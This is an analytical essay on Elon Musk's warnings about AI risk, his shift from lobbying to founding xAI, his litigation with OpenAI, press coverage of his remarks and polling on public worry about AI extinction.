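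Merging with AI protects people only if it happens before superintelligence arrives. Musk promised an announcement in "a few months", and Neuralink gave its first public presentation in July 2019. In January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, the company put its first implant in a person, allowing a paralyzed man to move a cursor by thought.

### Whether the fatalism holds together

In philosophy, fatalism is the view that what will happen will happen whatever anyone does. Musk's version combined a forecast that AI will escape human control, a judgement that his lobbying had failed, and a decision to worry less. None of these gives much support to the next.

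A few years of unsuccessful lobbying are weak evidence that AI must escape control. Musk may only have been early, or politicians may have needed to see a chatbot first. His forecast doesn't explain why the lobbying failed, either. If people will lose control because AI will be much cleverer than they are, regulation would never have preserved that control, and it hardly matters whether Obama and the governors took his advice. Musk could answer that slowing down would at least leave more time to make an uncontrollable AI kind. This fits his remark that the result "could be terrible and it could be great", but it is a reason to keep lobbying.

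Failure would justify worrying less if Musk had nothing left to try, since worry would then only make him miserable. Yet in the same conversation he recommended the insight committee as "probably a safer way to go about things" and described a company he had founded to improve humanity's chances. If the chance of human extinction were 20% and a determined effort would cut it to 19%, the effort would probably make no difference, but on average it would save 80 million of the world's eight billion people. Someone who believed those numbers might reasonably worry less, but would still have good reason to keep working to reduce the risk.

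Later he told Rogan, "I'd rather be optimistic and wrong than pessimistic and right," explaining that pessimists are miserable. This is sensible advice about mood, but it doesn't work for precautions, since in his own example a driver who wrongly expects not to crash is thrown through the windshield.

Muehlhauser thought Musk's manner was more telling than his words. He had met many machine-learning researchers who put the chance of AI destroying civilization at 5%, 15% or even 40% and didn't seem upset. Musk, by contrast, stared at the table, took a deep breath and looked dejected. Muehlhauser concluded that Musk felt the danger "in his bones". If so, Musk was sincere and probably more worried than he claimed to be.

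### The private emails of 2018

Musk didn't mention OpenAI when he and Rogan discussed AI, although it had been his main practical attempt to change how AI turned out. His emails from the same year, which became public through his lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, show that he had lost hope in OpenAI too.

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead Tesla's AI work, wrote to Musk that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing power, and that OpenAI couldn't raise money on that scale. He added that OpenAI might even be helping Google "for free" by publishing its research without being able to compete. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose self-driving cars would pay for the research once they worked, in perhaps two or three years. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman the next day, saying that Karpathy was "exactly right"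 and that only Tesla "could even hope to hold a candle to Google". Even with Tesla, he thought the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small, but he wrote that it "just isn't zero".

In December 2018, three months after the podcast, Musk said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said it needed "billions per year immediately". Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019 and much more later. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). GhanaWeb's *Elon Musk testifies in a case that could change the path* reports that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury Musk had "turned out to be very wrong about OpenAI". Musk was certainly wrong about how likely OpenAI was to get the money, but he was probably right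 that it couldn't catch Google without it.

Musk was fatalistic about politics and other people's laboratories, but not about his own plans, since he still meant to pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

### From lobbying to building

Musk later resumed lobbying. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to Edgerton (2023), he told a closed Senate meeting that September that he had raised the risks of superintelligence with senior officials in China. On 1 November he attended Britain's AI Safety Summit, where the British government announced an institute to test advanced models, something like the insight committee he had proposed.

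By then he also had an AI company, xAI, which he had announced in July 2023, less than four months after the pause letter. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious", because a curious AI would find humanity interesting and keep it around. Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni, who answered that models can't be curious because they aren't sentient. But a program can seek out new information without feeling anything, so sentience hardly matters. The weakness in Musk's argument is that a curious AI might find something else more interesting than people, or study them in ways they wouldn't like.

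Musk later began to give odds on how AI would turn out. In October 2024 he put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*. Back on Rogan's show in February 2025, he called a good outcome 80% likely, with "only 20% chance of annihilation", according to Sportskeeda. He didn't explain where the figures came from. When xAI launched its model Grok 4 that July, he said he had "reconciled" himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, and would at least like to be alive to see it, Fortune (2025) reported. He was expressing the same fatalism as in 2018, though he was now developing AI himself.

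He explained the change to Rogan in 2025. He said he had argued for slowing AI development for more than twenty years, then realized he could "either be a spectator or a participant". Participating would let him try to influence AI by building one that seeks the truth and "loves humanity", according to Rude Vulture, an entertainment site. But he still didn't expect people to stay in charge. In early 2026 he told the interviewers Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison that it would be "foolish to assume" that anyone could control AI a million times larger than all biological intelligence, so the best hope was to give it good values. Patel objected that physicists in Nazi Germany had sought the truth about nature and still served a terrible regime. Musk replied that those physicists were stuck in a system they couldn't escape, and that his approach offered only probabilities.

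His critics offer a simpler explanation, that he wants to control AI himself. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI calls his lawsuits "harassment" meant to help xAI. It also says that when the founders discussed succession in 2017, he surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI is his opponent and competitor, so its account needs caution. Either motive would lead him to found an AI company, but they differ in what he would do once safety became a burden to it, and his record there is mixed. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on xAI and its rivals. OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. But xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading laboratories usually publish (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*), though it published one the following month.

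The two explanations came up in court in April 2026, at the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI. Musk testified that AI "could kill us all", according to Roytburg, and that it could be smarter than any human as soon as the following year, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). With the jury out of the room, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told his lawyer it was "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field despite these risks. TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* reports that she added that some people didn't want to put humanity's future in his hands either. On 18 May the jury took two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed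 his claims, and that his lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

xAI had merged with SpaceX by the time of the trial, so SpaceX was one of the six companies that signed an accord on AI with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," although Musk had once told Rogan that companies shouldn't be their own referees.

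## Whether the two appearances changed public opinion

The audience figure for *Do You Trust This Computer?* comes from Musk, who tweeted that the film had drawn five million views in 36 hours. He had paid for the free streaming and wanted it to succeed, and a view may come from someone who left after two minutes. The first figure for the podcast came from an AFP news story, *Elon Musk muses about life over whiskey and weed* (Chapman, 2018), which put the live YouTube audience at nearly 90,000. The recording has since collected tens of millions of views there, though some people may have watched more than once.

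Even if all five million views came from different American adults, the film would have reached only about 2% of them. If one in five of those viewers became newly worried about AI, the national share of worried adults would rise by 0.4 percentage points. Ordinary opinion polls have a margin of error of three points or more, so the film could have changed a million people's minds without polls detecting it. To change the national figures measurably, Musk's warnings had to reach people who never saw the film or heard the podcast, and most of those people relied on the press to hear about them.

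### How the press retold the film

In his closing speech, Musk said that "if one company or small group of people" developed superintelligence, they could take over the world, according to the dialogue list from The Film Collaborative. Business Insider's *Elon Musk warns that creation of 'god-like' AI could doom mankind* quoted this condition, but the headline ended with "an eternity of robot dictatorship". Another headline, reposted by the nonprofit Lifeboat Foundation, attributed to Musk the line "We will all serve under an immortal ROBOT DICTATOR", which he doesn't speak in the film. The same article also changed "demon" to "devil" in his 2014 remark.

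In the film, Musk worried about how few people might own the AI, but some outlets made the danger depend on regulation instead. The Indian news site Firstpost wrote that AI "will become" an immortal dictator unless somebody regulates or controls it soon. Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* also made the danger depend on a lack of serious regulation.

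Journalists also disagreed about who the dictator would be. Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, wrote that anyone who developed superintelligence could become one, whereas the technology site GeekWire described an "evil but superintelligent computer" taking control. Musk's wording was ambiguous, but he didn't say the AI would be evil. He had described the dictator in order to recommend democratized AI, which neither Ducharme nor GeekWire mentioned. GeekWire did refer readers to Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, for a different view.

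### Marijuana and Tesla's shares

The press changed Musk's argument in April and mostly ignored it in September. CBS News' *Tesla's Elon Musk appears to smoke weed in Joe Rogan live interview* summed up the conversation as "technology, samurai swords and other topics". Bloomberg's *Weed, Flamethrowers, and AI* (2018) had AI in the headline but reported nothing Musk said about it. The story was mostly about his abandoned plan to take Tesla private, the resulting subpoena and lawsuits, and his health.

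Business reporters had some reason for this choice. A month earlier, Musk had tweeted that he had the money to buy out Tesla's shareholders at $420 a share, and he dropped the idea 17 days later. A photograph of him with a joint seemed relevant to investors who wanted to know whether he was fit to run the company.

Chapman's AFP article devoted more space to AI, reporting Musk's fatalism, his fear that people would use AI as a weapon, and his hope of merging with it. But the article left out the years of failed lobbying that preceded his fatalism.

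Three days after the podcast, Detrick (2018) wrote in *Elon Musk's Pot-Smoking Podcast Appearance Could Open an Air Force Investigation* that the incident had caused Tesla's stock "to plummet". The timing suggests a smaller effect. Financial Advisor (2018) reported that the shares were down 1.4% before American exchanges opened, when pictures of Musk smoking were already on Twitter. They closed about 6% lower, but that morning Tesla had also disclosed the resignation of its chief accounting officer, who had been there for about a month. Some investors may have disliked both, but most of the fall came after Tesla disclosed the resignation.

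### Risk amplification

Most people learn about dangers such as nuclear accidents from journalists, officials, celebrities and friends rather than from direct experience. Each of these sources decides what to pass on and how much to stress it. Social scientists call this process risk amplification, although it can also make a risk seem smaller. The change in public perception can then lead to new laws or research institutes.

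Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman used this framework to study what people posted about AI on Twitter from 2007 to 2018. They found that Twitter users mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They traced the change to the public statements of prominent experts, though an accident is the usual cause. Musk made his remark about summoning the demon in October 2014, and in December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end mankind.

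Twitter users had been reading about AI and extinction for more than three years when the film came out. This timing is evidence that Musk had influence in 2014, but also that he had no large effect in 2018, when he was repeating a familiar warning with better images. However, people don't believe everything they tweet about, and Twitter users are not typical of the public. Neri and Cozman also didn't trace how the idea spread from one user to another, so their data don't show how much of its spread was due to Musk, Hawking or Nick Bostrom's book.

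*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traced similar warnings from 2014 to 2018 through the press and into government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos concluded that "expanding experts", people with undoubted expertise in one field who speak with authority about another, had influenced policy documents while actual AI experts were largely absent from the debate. The article came out online on 30 September 2018, about three weeks after the podcast, so it is evidence about Musk's earlier warnings. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos named Hawking and Musk as popularizers of doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming. This criticism is only partly fair to Musk, because leading AI researchers had signed the 2015 open letter and Stuart Russell makes much the same case in the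 film, although journalists still put Musk in the headline.

Musk appeared often in AI news in those years. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analyzed eight months of reporting on AI in six British news outlets, and 12% of the articles mentioned him, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Some of those mentions may have been about cars. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, almost twice as many as relied on academics. Nearly 60% were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, so British readers heard far more about AI's uses than about the risk that it might kill them.

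### The surveys around 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults from 6 to 14 June 2018, two months after the film and three months before the podcast. They asked how humanity would be affected in the long run if machines could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 34% expected harm, including 12% who thought the result could be "extremely bad", possibly human extinction. More than a quarter expected a good result, and 18% didn't know.

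So about one American in eight chose the outcome that Musk had warned about. There are no results for the same question from shortly before the film, so the figure can't show whether he had persuaded any of them. Americans already thought advanced AI might be close before either appearance. In a pilot survey that Zhang and Dafoe ran on 13 and 14 July 2017, just before Musk's speech to the governors, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 44% chance of arriving within ten years. In June 2018 the median was 54%, but the definition and the method of recruiting people had changed, so the increase is weak evidence that opinion had changed. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061.

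Monmouth University's pollsters asked Americans the same questions in spring 2015 and January 2023, which allows a more direct comparison. Monmouth University (2023) published both sets of answers:

| | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard a lot about recent AI developments | 12% | 35% |
| Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 44% | 55% |
| Expected AI to do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
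| Expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |

The 11-point rise in existential worry is probably real. The margins of error were 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, which gives a margin of about 6.5 points for the difference (the square root of the sum of their squares). The 2015 margin doesn't include the effects of the sample's design, but correcting it as much as Monmouth corrected the 2023 margin would raise the margin for the difference only to about 7.6 points.

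Americans had become more worried about human extinction from AI, the danger that Musk and others kept describing, but not gloomier about AI in general. In 1987, 39% told another pollster that AI would do more harm than good, almost the same share as in 2015 and 2023. This contrast is the best evidence from the surveys that such warnings had some effect.

The change between the 2015 and 2023 polls is weak evidence that the two appearances had an effect. Monmouth University conducted the second poll two months after the release of ChatGPT, when 60% of Americans had already heard of such products. And if news of warnings had caused the worry, people who followed AI news should have been more worried than people who didn't. In 2015, Monmouth found that 44% of those who had heard a lot about AI were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing.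 It found no real difference in 2023 either. This doesn't rule out an effect, since people who follow AI news also hear more about its benefits.

In April 2019, seven months after the podcast, the polling firm HarrisX found that 57% of 1,004 registered voters considered AI a threat to the human race. A single poll can't show that fear was rising, though Palmer (2019) reported it in the *Daily Mail* as a sign that it was. The result also isn't comparable with Monmouth's 44%, because HarrisX's results have only two categories (the other 43% didn't see a threat), while Monmouth offered four degrees of worry.

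### The polls since ChatGPT

The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT spread. It then stayed between 50% and 52%, and was 52% in June 2026, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). Pew's series starts in 2021, so it can't show whether opinion changed in 2018, but it does show how much faster opinion moved once people could use the technology themselves.

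Fear of extinction has been less steady. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reported that the figure was 36% in late 2024, and YouGov found that it rose again after March 2025. Musk was almost constantly in the news in late 2024, when he was campaigning for Donald Trump and still warning about AI. A ten-point drop would be surprising if his warnings had much influence on the public by then.

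The results of the newest polls also depend heavily on wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible AI threat to human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters a few months earlier, in which 27% thought extinction from AI likely and only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. People can be concerned about a danger they think is unlikely, and many of those who did think extinction likely gave priority to other issues.

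Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI is rare. Even more of this data wouldn't separate the effect of Musk's two appearances from that of other events. Between Monmouth's two polls, for example, a program beat the world's best Go players, voice assistants became common and ChatGPT appeared. To measure Musk's effect, a pollster would have had to question the same people before and after April or September 2018, and compare those who watched him with similar people who didn't.

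### Evidence from experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. They assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) reports that the catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but people remained more worried about present harms, and the warnings didn't distract them from those harms.

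This makes it plausible that the headlines of April 2018 frightened some readers, at least for a while. It also weakens a common objection to Musk's warnings, that talk of extinction makes people neglect the damage AI is already doing. The objection may still hold for newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. A story about an AI dictator can push one about biased software off the front page, even if a reader who saw both would care about both.

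A live event can apparently shift opinion a good deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion raised their median estimate of the risk from AI developed "unimpeded" from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. This is some evidence that the film shifted opinion, since fewer people knew much about AI in 2018. But an audience that starts at 50% is not typical, and people who have just listened to a persuasive speaker may think differently a month later.

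Neither study tests whether attributing the warning to Musk changes its effect. An experiment could test this by showing people the "immortal dictator" passage under his name, an AI researcher's name or no name.

### Trust in Musk

A Pew survey in early 2025 found that 54% of American adults had an unfavorable view of Musk and 42% a favorable one. By then he was running a cost-cutting program for President Trump, and opinion of him had divided along party lines. In 2018 most people knew him for cars and rockets, so the survey is a poor guide to how much his first listeners trusted him. It is a better guide to how people who see the clips today regard him.

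YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. If concern depended on trust in Musk, it should have grown among conservatives as he became their ally, so he can hardly have been leading opinion on the subject by then. Liberals may have grown more worried because they came to distrust the AI companies and a government friendly to them.

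The public has come closer to Musk's old position on regulation. In January 2023 Monmouth University found 55% in favor of a federal AI agency modeled on the one that approves medicines, which Musk proposed on a later visit to Rogan's show. Support was 70% among Democrats and 36% among Republicans. In Pew's surveys from 2024, majorities of both parties worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. But *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Musk faced both kinds of distrust for part of 2025, when he worked for the government while running an AI company.

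### The clips since 2018

Rogan later reshared part of the 2018 conversation, predicting that it would appear in a documentary in 2050, after AI had taken over the world. In the clip, as Sportskeeda quotes it, Musk lists the people he had warned, from Obama to the governors, and concludes, "No one seems to realize where this is going." The clip includes Musk's account of his failed lobbying, which AFP had left out, without the two hours of other talk. Sportskeeda exaggerated by writing that the two men agreed humanity was "doomed to be surpassed", and it compared the future they described to the film *I, Robot*.

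Clips like this also flatter Musk, because people share old predictions that seem to be coming true. His warning that nobody was listening looks better since ChatGPT came out. People are less likely to repost his line "We have five years."

Rogan, who had preferred Musk to the government in 2018, seems to have changed his mind about regulation. In June 2025 he spent about twelve minutes of an episode on AI safety and was appalled that a budget bill before Congress would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Musk may have prompted Rogan's concern, but so may ChatGPT, which had been public for two and a half years by then.
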